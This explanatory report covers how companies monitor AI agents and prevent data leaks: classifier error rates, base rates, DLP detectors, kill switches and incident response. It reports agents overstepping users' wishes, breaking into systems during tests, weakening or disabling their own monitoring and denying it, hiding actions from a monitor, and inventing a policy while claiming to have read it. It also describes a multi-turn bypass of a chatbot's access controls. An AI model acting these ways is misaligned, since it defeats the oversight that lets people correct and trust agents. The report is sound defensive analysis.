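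The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had approved something earlier. Leaving out the results keeps planted instructions away from the classifier. If instructions planted on a web page lead the agent to try to send the company's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still block the action because the user didn't ask for it.

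Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or results, it can't always check the basis for an action. If the developer says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. It may also be unable to determine what an existing script does when the agent asks to run it. But Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

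Delegation needs extra checks because an agent that is given a task by another agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so an unauthorised task can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back, in case a planted instruction changed what it was doing, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

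### What auto mode catches and misses

Anthropic tested both stages of the classifier in March 2026:

| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast filter had flagged. It can't catch dangerous actions that the filter missed, because it examines only what the filter flags.

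The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for a company worried about an overeager agent, because those actions really happened. It is also the least precise, because it represents about nine misses out of 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstep that nobody noticed.

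In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects. Users can help by saying exactly what the agent may change.

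Anthropic later paid for outside tests, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, which inflates the improvement. But on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier still caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

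Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. This is only limited evidence that auto mode itself helps, because about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks.

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test, so a company that wants to know the rate for its own work has to test auto mode on examples from that work.

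### Why most alarms are false

A false-positive rate of 0.4% sounds low, but dangerous actions are rare, so most alarms can still be false. Suppose a million actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous. With the March error rates:

- Of the 100 dangerous actions, the classifier blocks 83 and misses 17.
- Of the 999,900 harmless actions, it blocks 0.4%, or about 4,000.
- The share of blocked actions that are dangerous is 83 ÷ (83 + 4,000), or about 2%.

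About 49 of every 50 alarms are therefore false, although the classifier labels more than 99% of actions correctly. The fast filter alone would catch about 93 dangerous actions but raise roughly 85,000 false alarms. Adding the second stage misses ten of those dangerous actions but avoids 81,000 of the false alarms.

The result depends on the base rate, meaning how common dangerous actions are. If 2% of the million actions were dangerous instead of 0.01%, about 81% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Real base rates vary. Zhang found severe cases of an agent weakening oversight of its work in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection, but in none of about 3,700 sessions at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. The rate per action would be much lower, because a session can contain hundreds of actions. A supplier that advertises what share of its alarms are correct should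 therefore say how common the harm was in its test.

Having a person review all 4,083 alarms at three minutes each would take about 204 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The agent would have to wait for each review, and the reviewer would see 49 harmless actions for each dangerous one. Under these conditions, people start approving requests without reading them.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the decision. After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way, so the mistake leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

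Auto mode stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 checked actions to produce 20 refusals from false positives alone, so most harmless sessions should never reach that limit.

The danger is that a refused agent can try again. If it kept rewording a dangerous action and each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, it would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The true chance is probably lower for an agent that obeys the instruction to stop, and could be higher for one that learns from the reasons given for each refusal. For actions such as large payments, a company may prefer to end the task at the first refusal and accept the inconvenience.

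The number of refusals is also weak evidence of whether a monitor is working. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a typical session sends 26 actions to the classifier, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce refusals in about 10% of sessions even if every action were harmless. A company can learn more by having someone review a random sample of refusals, perhaps 50 a month, and judge which were right.

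### When to use a fixed rule

IMDA suggests using fixed tests for structured tool calls and having a model or a person evaluate an agent's unstructured reasoning. This advice is about testing agents before launch, but the distinction also applies to live monitoring. Software can check the payee and amount in a payment request against the supplier file and the spending limit, but a fixed rule can't reliably identify a threatening email to a customer.

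Many of the controls that IMDA recommends for tools are fixed rules. A company can make its tools reject inputs in the wrong format, withhold permission to change sensitive databases, and let agents connect only to servers on an approved list. IMDA describes a test by Google and the Singapore government in which testers had an agent talk to a malicious chatbot. In some cases, the agent opened arbitrary web addresses because the chatbot told it to. A similar list of approved websites would prevent this without anyone having to recognise the malicious message.

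A fixed rule can also remove the cause of an error that a model would otherwise have to detect. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that uses a client's documents to answer security questionnaires. One model judges whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence, and numerical scores provide a second check. The software stops the agent after three failed attempts to pass both checks. But early versions kept using expired documents. Cyber Sierra labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that ordinary software, rather than a model, could exclude the old ones.

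A company should therefore write a fixed rule when it can state exactly what is forbidden and the software can reliably get the facts it needs to apply the rule. Such rules are most valuable for actions the company could never accept or undo. A model's judgement is better where the harm depends on meaning or the user's intent, and where the company can tolerate some errors. Using both helps because they tend to miss different things, as Yang found in an experiment with rules and judges.

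Product descriptions can blur the difference between controls that depend on a classifier and controls that don't. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. Users can get around these only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves. But a classifier still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so a hard deny can miss a well-disguised leak. A network setting that blocks every unapproved address only has to check the address.

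### How well AI developers monitor their own agents

AI developers also monitor the agents that their own employees use. These developers have more access to their models than any customer does, including to the models' full reasoning, so the difficulties they have with monitoring are likely to affect other companies too.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI uses a language model to review its internal coding agents' reasoning and tool calls, and sends people only the sessions that look problematic. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a version that reviewed sessions after the agents had acted, though OpenAI planned to block high-risk actions before they happened. The system can work quickly, and flagged an agent within 15 minutes in one case linked from *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026).

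OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. This is hard to measure when misses are rare. In the base-rate example, the classifier blocks 4,083 of the million actions and leaves 17 dangerous ones among the remaining nearly 996,000. Someone who carefully read 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 16% chance of finding a dangerous one. Developers therefore test their monitors with synthetic attacks, but a monitor may do better on these than on real misbehaviour.

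A monitor also can't catch anything in sessions it doesn't cover. OpenAI had earlier put the share of agent activity outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%. In October 2026, METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The two figures may not count the same traffic. METR also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said it fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

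METR also has doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Their criticism concerns how Anthropic oversees its own use of agents, so it doesn't contradict the test results for auto mode.

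Harmful actions can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's own searches show. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 records, but that scan missed some tests in which the model had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found nothing else as serious, but it came months too late to prevent the break-ins.

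A monitor's detection rate applies only to the sessions it checks. If it catches 83% of dangerous actions in those sessions but checks only 75% of all sessions, it catches about 62% overall, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in the rest. They may be more common there, since unmonitored agents are often unofficial or unusual. A company can estimate its monitoring coverage by comparing the number of model calls on its provider's bill with the number its monitor checked. This can reveal an approved agent that somebody forgot to connect to the monitor, but not agents that employees run through personal accounts.

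Even monitoring with complete coverage is reliable only if the records are trustworthy. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security equipment. Otherwise an agent that can edit its own log could delete the evidence before the monitor reads it.

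## Detecting data leakage as it happens

A monitor built to catch harmful actions can miss a leak, because data often leaks through ordinary steps such as pasting text, answering a question or sending an email. Whether the step is a leak depends on who receives the information, so a detector has to consider both the data and the recipient. Data can leak by three routes, all of which appear in advice from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre:

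| Route | Example at the manufacturer | What a detector must know |
|---|---|---|
| An employee gives data to an outside AI service | A buyer pastes a supplier's contract into a personal chatbot account | What the text contains, and which service and account will receive it |
| An internal assistant shows a colleague what that person may not see | A clerk asks about pay and gets a manager's salary | What the person asking is entitled to see |
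| An agent or manipulated assistant sends data out | The delivery agent emails one supplier's prices to another | What the message contains, and where it is going |

Access rights can't stop the first kind of leak, because the buyer is entitled to read the contract. The company therefore has to check what employees send.

### How software checks a prompt

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data that is about to leave a device, application or network. It can warn the sender, remove part of the data or block it. Companies used DLP for email and file transfers long before chatbots existed. With a prompt, it works roughly as follows:

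1. The employee types or pastes some text, or attaches a file, and presses send. The software holds the request and extracts the text from any file.
2. It identifies the AI service and, if it can, whether the employee is using a company account or a personal one.
3. It runs one or more detectors on the text.
4. A rule combines the results with the destination. For example, a contract may go to the approved assistant but not to a personal account.
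5. The software allows the prompt, warns the employee, redacts the sensitive part or blocks the whole prompt. It then records what it did. (If the record includes the prompt, the log now contains the sensitive data too.)

A company can run this check in four places:

| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Text and files that employees enter on AI websites, and often the account they use | Other browsers and desktop apps |
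| Device | Files, copied text and desktop apps | Personal phones and computers |
| Network gateway | Traffic from many devices, if the company can decrypt it | Devices that connect another way |
| The AI service's own interface for business customers | Prompts in the company's account, even from a phone | Personal accounts and every other service |

Some services let the company's software inspect a prompt before the model receives it. Others only supply a record afterwards, when the provider already has the data.

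### Three prompts

An accounts clerk asks a chatbot why a payment from card 4111 1111 1111 1111 failed. (This is a standard test number, not a real card.) The monitoring software looks for 16 digits. Order numbers can also have 16 digits, so it then tests the check digit, the last digit of the card number, which depends on all the others. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. In this example, the eight undoubled 1s add up to 8, the seven doubled 1s to 14, and the doubled 4 to 8, which makes 30. Only about one random number in ten passes, so this test removes roughly 90% of such false alarms.

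Redacting the number is usually the best response, because the model can explain failed payments without it. But the pattern misses a number that the clerk writes out in words or splits between two messages.

Next, a buyer pastes a 200-word clause from a supplier's contract and asks what it means. Contracts have no standard pattern to search for, but the company may have registered this one with the DLP software. The software converts every overlapping run of, say, eight words in the contract into a short code called a fingerprint. It then fingerprints the prompt the same way and looks for matches. The clause produces 193 fingerprints, and changing one word alters at most eight of them, so the software can still recognize the clause after light editing, but not after it has been reworded or translated. Fingerprints can also cause false alarms when a harmless document uses the same standard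 legal wording.

If the buyer uploads the whole file, the software can check the file's sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", which a person or program attached earlier. This check is quick, but it depends on the label being right, and text copied out of the file may lose the label.

Finally, a finance manager types, "We'll probably join up with our main rival in spring and need only one of the two northern factories. How should I tell the staff?" This prompt could do the most damage of the three, but it contains no card number, copied passage or label. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) argues that traditional DLP is generally weak at catching such leaks, because employees now share information with AI in fragments that may each look harmless. Akamai sells security software, but the merger prompt supports its argument.

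A classifier trained on examples of confidential and ordinary text has some chance of catching the merger plan. It can't determine from the words alone whether the merger is real, already public or an exercise from a management course, so a warning is often better than a block. The software could prompt the manager to confirm whether the plan is public and offer a link to the approved assistant. This helps prevent careless leaks, though a dishonest manager could still submit the plan.

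Redaction wouldn't help with this prompt because the plan itself is the secret, but it works much better on names and numbers. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a system that replaces personal data with stand-ins before a prompt goes to an outside model, then restores the originals in the answer. In a test with 1,124 queries, none of the personal data the researchers had marked reached the model.

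Even thorough redaction leaves clues about the user. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages in which ChatGPT users stated their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then asked a language model to infer users' traits from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false guesses, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. However, it misclassified half of the women as men. Even with such errors, a provider with months of an employee's redacted prompts might still be able to infer a good deal about the employee's work.

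### How accurate the detectors are

Most published tests of these detectors cover personal data. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that relies heavily on patterns, has produced very different results in them:

- In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), it found 75% of the personal data in maths tutoring text, but only 25% of the items it flagged were personal data. It often mistook numbers in the exercises for identifiers.
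- In *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several collections of text, it found 13% of the items, and 15% of its flags were correct. It found none of the 23 card numbers. The scoring was strict, because a detector had to mark exactly the right characters and name the right type of data.
- In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for the language model GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found just 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones.

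The tool may have missed the card numbers because the test was flawed. If someone invented the numbers without valid check digits, software that tests those digits would be right to ignore them. The manufacturer should probably worry more about the maths result, because its prompts are full of part numbers and quantities.

Language models did much better in *REDACT* but still missed about a quarter of the most sensitive items. They are also slower than pattern matching. If an outside provider runs the model that checks the prompts, the check itself sends the data outside the company.

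*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that a detector with a good benchmark score can still flag a lot of harmless text. The study therefore used 100,000 real conversations to adjust each detector to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless inputs, then compared how much personal data each one found. At a rate of 0.1%, a company whose staff send 18,000 harmless prompts a month would get about 18 false alarms.

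These tests are weak evidence of how well the software detects source code, contracts or merger plans. Netskope, which sells DLP, found that source code accounted for 42% of its customers' AI-related data violations in 2025. Regulated data, which includes personal, financial and health data, accounted for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%. A company that tests its software only on names and card numbers may therefore learn nothing about most of what its staff leak.

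### How much sensitive data employees share

Samsung banned tools such as ChatGPT in 2023 after an accidental leak, according to a news report cited in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026). Expertise doesn't reliably prevent such leaks. In early 2026, news outlets reported that an official had put internal documents from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, into ChatGPT. Akamai notes that the documents were unclassified but not meant for public AI systems.

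The largest measurements come from companies that sell DLP or similar monitoring. They include Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026), LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) and Netskope's yearly threat report. Independent measurements come from Zaman and Garimella, and from Grosse and Ebert (2025) in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*.

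| Source | Sells monitoring? | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security | Yes | Browser monitoring of 22.5 million prompts and uploads at US and UK companies in 2025 | 579,113 exposures, or 2.6 per 100 prompts and uploads |
| LayerX | Yes | Monitoring of employees' AI conversations | 6.48% of conversations contained sensitive data |
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Monitoring of data movements at 222 companies in 2025 | 39.7% of interactions involved sensitive data |
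| Netskope | Yes | Monitoring of customers' use of AI apps in 2025 | 223 violations a month at the average organisation |
| Grosse and Ebert | No | Survey of 601 people in the UK who regularly used chatbots at work, mid-2024 | 19% never removed sensitive details |
| Zaman and Garimella | No | 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34.5% contained personal information |

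Much of the variation comes from what each source counted. Cyberhaven included copying and pasting as well as prompts, and counted data as sensitive if it was sensitive under the customer's rules. A cautious customer that labels most of its files sensitive therefore raises the rate without being at greater risk. Zaman and Garimella's figure is high partly because they studied people's private conversations and used twenty categories of personal information.

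LayerX counted whole conversations, which average about five prompts. If each flagged conversation contained one sensitive prompt, the rate would be about 1.3% of prompts. Netskope's 223 violations are about 1.2% of the 18,000 prompts it reports for a typical organisation. Three of the four sellers' figures therefore suggest that roughly 1% to 3% of prompts contain something sensitive, far below 39.7%.

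Even one seller's figures can change with the sample. Harmonic Security found sensitive data in nearly one in ten prompts in late 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Study finds nearly one in 10 generative AI prompts in business disclose* (2025). Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) reports a rate of 4.37% across a million prompts in the second quarter of 2025. The rate for the whole of 2025 was 2.6%, but Harmonic was also monitoring many more tools, so the drop may not mean that employees were becoming more careful. Translation and design tools made up more than a quarter of the prompts and uploads in the full-year sample but very few of the exposures. Without them, the rate would have been about 3.5%.

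Uploaded files deserve more attention than typed prompts. Harmonic Security reported that 22% of the 20,000 files it examined in the second quarter of 2025 contained sensitive data, about five times the rate for prompts. It reported 26.4% for the following quarter.

All the sellers benefit from alarming numbers, but their figures could also be too low, because software counts only what it recognises. Half of the organisations that Netskope studied had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, so many of their leaks would not have appeared as violations.

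Surveys avoid the sellers' bias, but people may forget or hide what they shared. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 29% of those who used chatbots at work said they never entered sensitive information, and 22% said they always removed it. At least 92% said they had never shared a password, passport number or bank account. But in a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% admitted sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*.

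### Personal accounts and shadow AI

Personal accounts are the clearest danger, because the company's agreements with AI providers don't cover them. Harmonic traced 98,034 exposures, or 17% of the total, to free personal accounts. That is about one for every 230 prompts and uploads. Some of the other 83% may have been legitimate uses of an approved assistant.

Estimates of personal account use vary widely. LayerX found that 62% of ChatGPT conversations at its customers ran through personal accounts, while Cyberhaven put personal use of ChatGPT at 32%. Across all AI services, LayerX's figure was 47%. About another 8% of conversations used a company login with a personal licence. An employee might easily mistake this for a company account, and a DLP rule that checks only the email address would treat it as one.

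Shadow AI also includes many little-known tools. Akamai, which has bought LayerX and uses its data, reports that more than 20% of staff on average use each of the four most popular AI apps, but fewer than 5% use any app outside the top ten. Harmonic found that six apps accounted for 92.6% of exposures. Controlling those six would address most of the known exposures, though a rarely used app can still be dangerous if nobody has checked what it does with the data.

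AI browser extensions with permission to read web pages can collect data without anyone pasting it. LayerX found that roughly 15% of employees at small and medium-sized organisations had an AI browser extension, and that nearly three-quarters of these extensions requested high or critical permissions. A company that checks only what employees paste would miss this, so it also needs a list of installed extensions.

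### Does blocking drive employees to unapproved tools?

Critics of blocking argue that employees will switch to something the company can't monitor. Harmonic, which sells an alternative to blocking, says that people whose employer blocks personal accounts turn to their own devices, home networks or other AI services. This is plausible, and AWS's interviews with executives also linked slow approval to shadow AI, but Harmonic doesn't measure how many people switch.

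Harmonic describes one organisation whose engineers used fifteen coding tools. The organisation provided an approved tool and installed software that detected passwords and keys in all fifteen, rather than blocking fourteen of them. Harmonic says that exposure of these credentials fell to zero. The organisation didn't try blocking the tools, so the example can't show that blocking would have done worse.

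About 90% of organisations in Netskope's data block some AI apps, and the average organisation actively blocks ten. Over a year, the number of AI apps that Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number in use at an organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope, which sells software that blocks apps, attributes this small increase to blocking. However, most new apps might have attracted few users anyway, and Netskope can't count the apps employees use on their own phones.

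Its figures on accounts are more informative. The share of AI users with organisation-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62% in a year, while the share using personal ones fell from 78% to 47%. The total number of AI users also tripled, so if these averages describe the same organisations, the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80%. The fall in share is consistent with people giving up personal accounts when their employer provides a good alternative. But the share using both kinds of account grew from 4% to 9%, so an approved assistant doesn't always replace a personal one.

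None of this shows that blocking generally backfires. Blocking an app that few people need is probably safe, and blocking a popular one without offering a substitute is riskier. The manufacturer can test this when it blocks a tool. If only 120 of the tool's 200 users start using the approved assistant, it should ask some of the other 80 what they do now.

### When an internal assistant reveals too much

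An internal assistant usually inherits the permissions of the person using it, so it can search any file that person can open. Employees can often open files that nobody meant to share with them. For example, a manager may have saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can read. A clerk who previously had to know where to look can now ask the assistant what team leaders earn and get the figures in seconds. The permission check works as designed, and the data never crosses the company's network boundary, so data loss prevention (DLP) on outgoing traffic doesn't detect the leak.

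Before launching an AI assistant, the company can look for sensitive files that too many people can open. For example, it might search for apparent payroll records that more than 50 people can read, and correct their permissions. Once the assistant is running, software can withhold an answer that uses a passage labelled for human resources if the person asking works elsewhere, but this check would not catch information from an unlabelled spreadsheet.

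Excluding every document that contains something confidential is too crude. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that handle company data, points out that many files mix sensitive and harmless information. If a staff directory lists both phone numbers and salaries, excluding it means the assistant can't use it to look up phone numbers, while including it exposes the salaries. The company could instead give the assistant a tool that returns only the columns each employee is allowed to see. IMDA similarly suggests filtering sensitive data in the connection between an agent and the company's systems, so that the model never receives it.

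A test at City Developments (CDL), a Singapore property company, illustrates the risk of relying on a model to enforce access rules. Managers use CDL's chatbot to ask about several parts of the business. A supervisor agent works out which part a question concerns, checks whether the user may see that data, and passes permitted questions to a specialised agent. It is supposed to refuse the rest before the system retrieves any data.

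According to the case study *CityInsights*, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven accounts across four areas of the business, in about 1,000 interactions. The chatbot generally refused direct requests for data that an account wasn't entitled to see, and it refused an indirect request at the start of a new session. But the same indirect request succeeded when the testers asked several legitimate questions first. Neither the earlier questions nor the indirect wording was enough alone. In some cases, the testers offered partly correct information, and the chatbot used restricted data to confirm or correct it.

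CDL fixed the problem, and a second round of tests confirmed that the bypass no longer worked. However, the chatbot, which had previously explained well how it reached its answers, now refused to do so. A company that tests only whether a fix stops the leak would miss this kind of damage. The work took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50. The case study doesn't give the number of successful attempts, so the chatbot's leak rate is unknown.

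A stronger design would have the database check the user's rights at every query. Even if the supervisor agent then misjudged a question, it would not reveal a hotel's revenue, because the figure would never reach the model. The company can also keep testing the chatbot each night after launch, using an account with no access to financial data. The test account could hold a long, friendly conversation with the chatbot and then ask for a figure indirectly. If the chatbot gives the right figure, the software alerts the security team.

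### When an agent sends data out

An agent can leak data without any attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 660 test runs by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. Three unnamed models were given guidelines on handling data and did routine work, such as handling refunds and setting up accounts for new employees. The best model met every safety condition in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's, while the weakest did so in 14% and 3%. The standard is demanding because one lapse fails the whole run. The best model met about 80% of the individual conditions.

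In one run, a customer-service agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy. It said it had read the policy, but it had invented one and followed that. Telling the agent to consult the policy was therefore useless, but software could have stopped the task when the file failed to open.

Strict instructions can still reduce leaks. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents named Alice and Carol each had a private preference not to work with Bob. Seven models each did ten runs at each of three levels of confidentiality, giving 140 chances per level to disclose the preference. The agents disclosed it 71% of the time at the lowest level, 29% at the middle level and 1% at the strictest. In one of the two disclosures at the strictest level, the agent explained that the obstacle was having to spend two weeks working with Bob. A filter that looked for an explicit statement of the preference could easily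 miss this.

Instructions are less reliable when an outsider is trying to override them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that could have let an outsider obtain a company's data without any action by an employee. Before an agent runs, Willison's three-part test can identify whether it is exposed to this kind of theft. Once the agent is running, the company can check where it sends data, how much it sends, and whether the data includes planted markers.

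A destination check compares each recipient with an approved list before the data leaves. It should cover web addresses and shared folders as well as email. It also needs to identify the account, because an attacker may use the same file-sharing service as the company. The check misses cases where an approved recipient shouldn't get this particular information. Rules based on the agent's earlier steps can catch some of these cases.

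Markers are false records that the company plants among real ones. For example, the broadband company might add 20 invented customers, each with an email address it secretly controls, to a database of 10,000. If one of these addresses appears in an outgoing message, the software can block the message and raise an alarm. If the software misses the address, an email sent to it may later reveal the theft. False alarms should be rare as long as the company excludes the markers from its mailings and other legitimate transfers.

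The chance of catching a thief depends on how much the thief takes. If someone takes a random fraction *f* of the database, and the database contains *m* markers, the chance that the stolen data includes at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

With 20 markers, someone who takes 5% of the records has about a 64% chance of taking at least one marker, and someone who takes 10% has about an 88% chance. For a single record, the chance is about 0.2%. Markers won't help if the agent summarises the records instead of copying them.

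A check on volume can limit the loss without identifying the data. If the repairs agent normally sends contractors about 30 customer records a day, the company might pause it when it tries to send the hundredth. A storm could cause a false alarm, and a person would then have to raise the limit. The software should count records across all the agent's messages, and over months as well as days, to catch data that leaks a little at a time.

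These checks don't stop an agent from sending the right recipient more details than necessary. When Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant or acted as if it had to include all the information it had. A company could have another model check for unnecessary details, but that model would also make mistakes. In the Singaporean and Korean tests, human reviewers disagreed with a model's safety judgements 18% of the time, often because the model treated merely reading sensitive data as a leak. Where an application requires a fixed set of facts, giving the agent only those facts is safer.

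## Stopping an agent, keeping records and reporting incidents

After a monitor detects a harmful action or a leak, someone has to stop the agent, repair the damage and find out what happened. Suppose a fraudster gets a false bank account into the manufacturer's supplier file, then emails the accounts department a series of convincing invoices. The invoice agent pays two of them. When it requests a third payment, a monitor notices that nobody ordered the parts and refuses the request. That stops only one payment, so the company has to do more:

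| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | The third payment doesn't go out | The agent can try again, or do something else |
| Pause the agent | It takes no further actions, and its work stays available for inspection | Agents it has given tasks to may carry on |
| Withdraw its credentials | Company systems reject it even if the pause fails | Data it has copied, and any forgotten key it has found |
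| Undo its changes | The bank may recover the payments, and staff can correct the records | Emails that people have already read |

Pausing an agent is usually a better first step than shutting it down, because a shutdown can erase the working text that shows which email misled it. IMDA describes an arrangement in which a person can pause an agent or take over its work at any time. A mistaken pause would delay the manufacturer by perhaps an hour, so the company could let anyone in the accounts department pause the agent but only the agent's owner restart it. Before restarting it, the owner should check for half-finished tasks. If the agent had paid a genuine invoice but not yet marked it as paid, someone might pay it again.

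Undoing an agent's changes is easier if the software saves the old value before each change. Suppose the agent also amended 12 purchase orders to match the false invoices. Restoring all 12 could overwrite a correction that a buyer has made since. The software can safely restore any order that still contains exactly what the agent wrote, and a buyer should check the rest.

### The kill switch

A kill switch lets a person stop a running agent. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the software that authorises actions checks the switch each time the agent requests one, so the agent stops at its next request. Withdrawing credentials is slower. If a credential lasts five minutes and the agent requests a payment every ten seconds, up to 30 more payments could go out before the credential expires.

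The lookup has to be fast because every action waits for it. A lookup that takes a hundredth of a second adds 50 seconds to a coding task with 5,000 steps, but one that takes a fifth of a second adds nearly 17 minutes, and developers will look for ways to avoid it. The switch must also take effect quickly. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that operators hesitate to use a slow one.

Keeping a copy of the switch's setting beside each agent can speed up the lookup. But if updates take two seconds to reach the copies, the agent has two more seconds to act. If the connection breaks, the copy could keep showing "running" indefinitely. Each copy should therefore expire after a few seconds without an update, and the software should then treat the agent as stopped.

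A kill switch can't recall a payment the bank has accepted. A switch that works by refusing requests also can't stop a script already running on a server or a job the agent has scheduled for later. The company can look for these gaps in a drill by stopping a working agent and timing how long everything it started takes to stop.

### When the control system is down

A control fails closed if its breakdown blocks the actions it normally checks, and fails open if its breakdown lets them through. Oswal and Cadeddu's system fails closed for every action, but a company could instead choose separately for each type of action:

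| Action | Harm if nobody checks it | Harm if it has to wait | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public price list | Very little | A short delay | Allow it |
| Pay a supplier | A loss the company may not recover | A late payment | Refuse it |
| Tell a repair contractor which households depend on medical equipment | Health data may reach the wrong person | Someone may go without help | Refuse it, and have an employee phone the contractor |

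The company has to make these choices in advance and store them somewhere that still works when the main system fails. Because an attacker could deliberately cause a failure, only actions that would be harmless even if an attacker controlled the agent should fail open.

The log can also fail while the checks still work. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the system continues if it fails to log an undefined action, because the software has already refused the action and the company loses only the record of it. When the software allows an action, the system saves the decision before the agent proceeds, since otherwise an agent could make payments that left no record.

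Unnoticed failures are worse. Besides the component that verified no records for fifty days, Oswal and Cadeddu found a list of alerts that no software was evaluating and a readiness check that could never report a problem. All three looked healthy because they reported no problems. A status page should instead show evidence that a component is working, such as the time of the last record it verified.

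### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent should therefore not have permission to change or switch off its own monitor.

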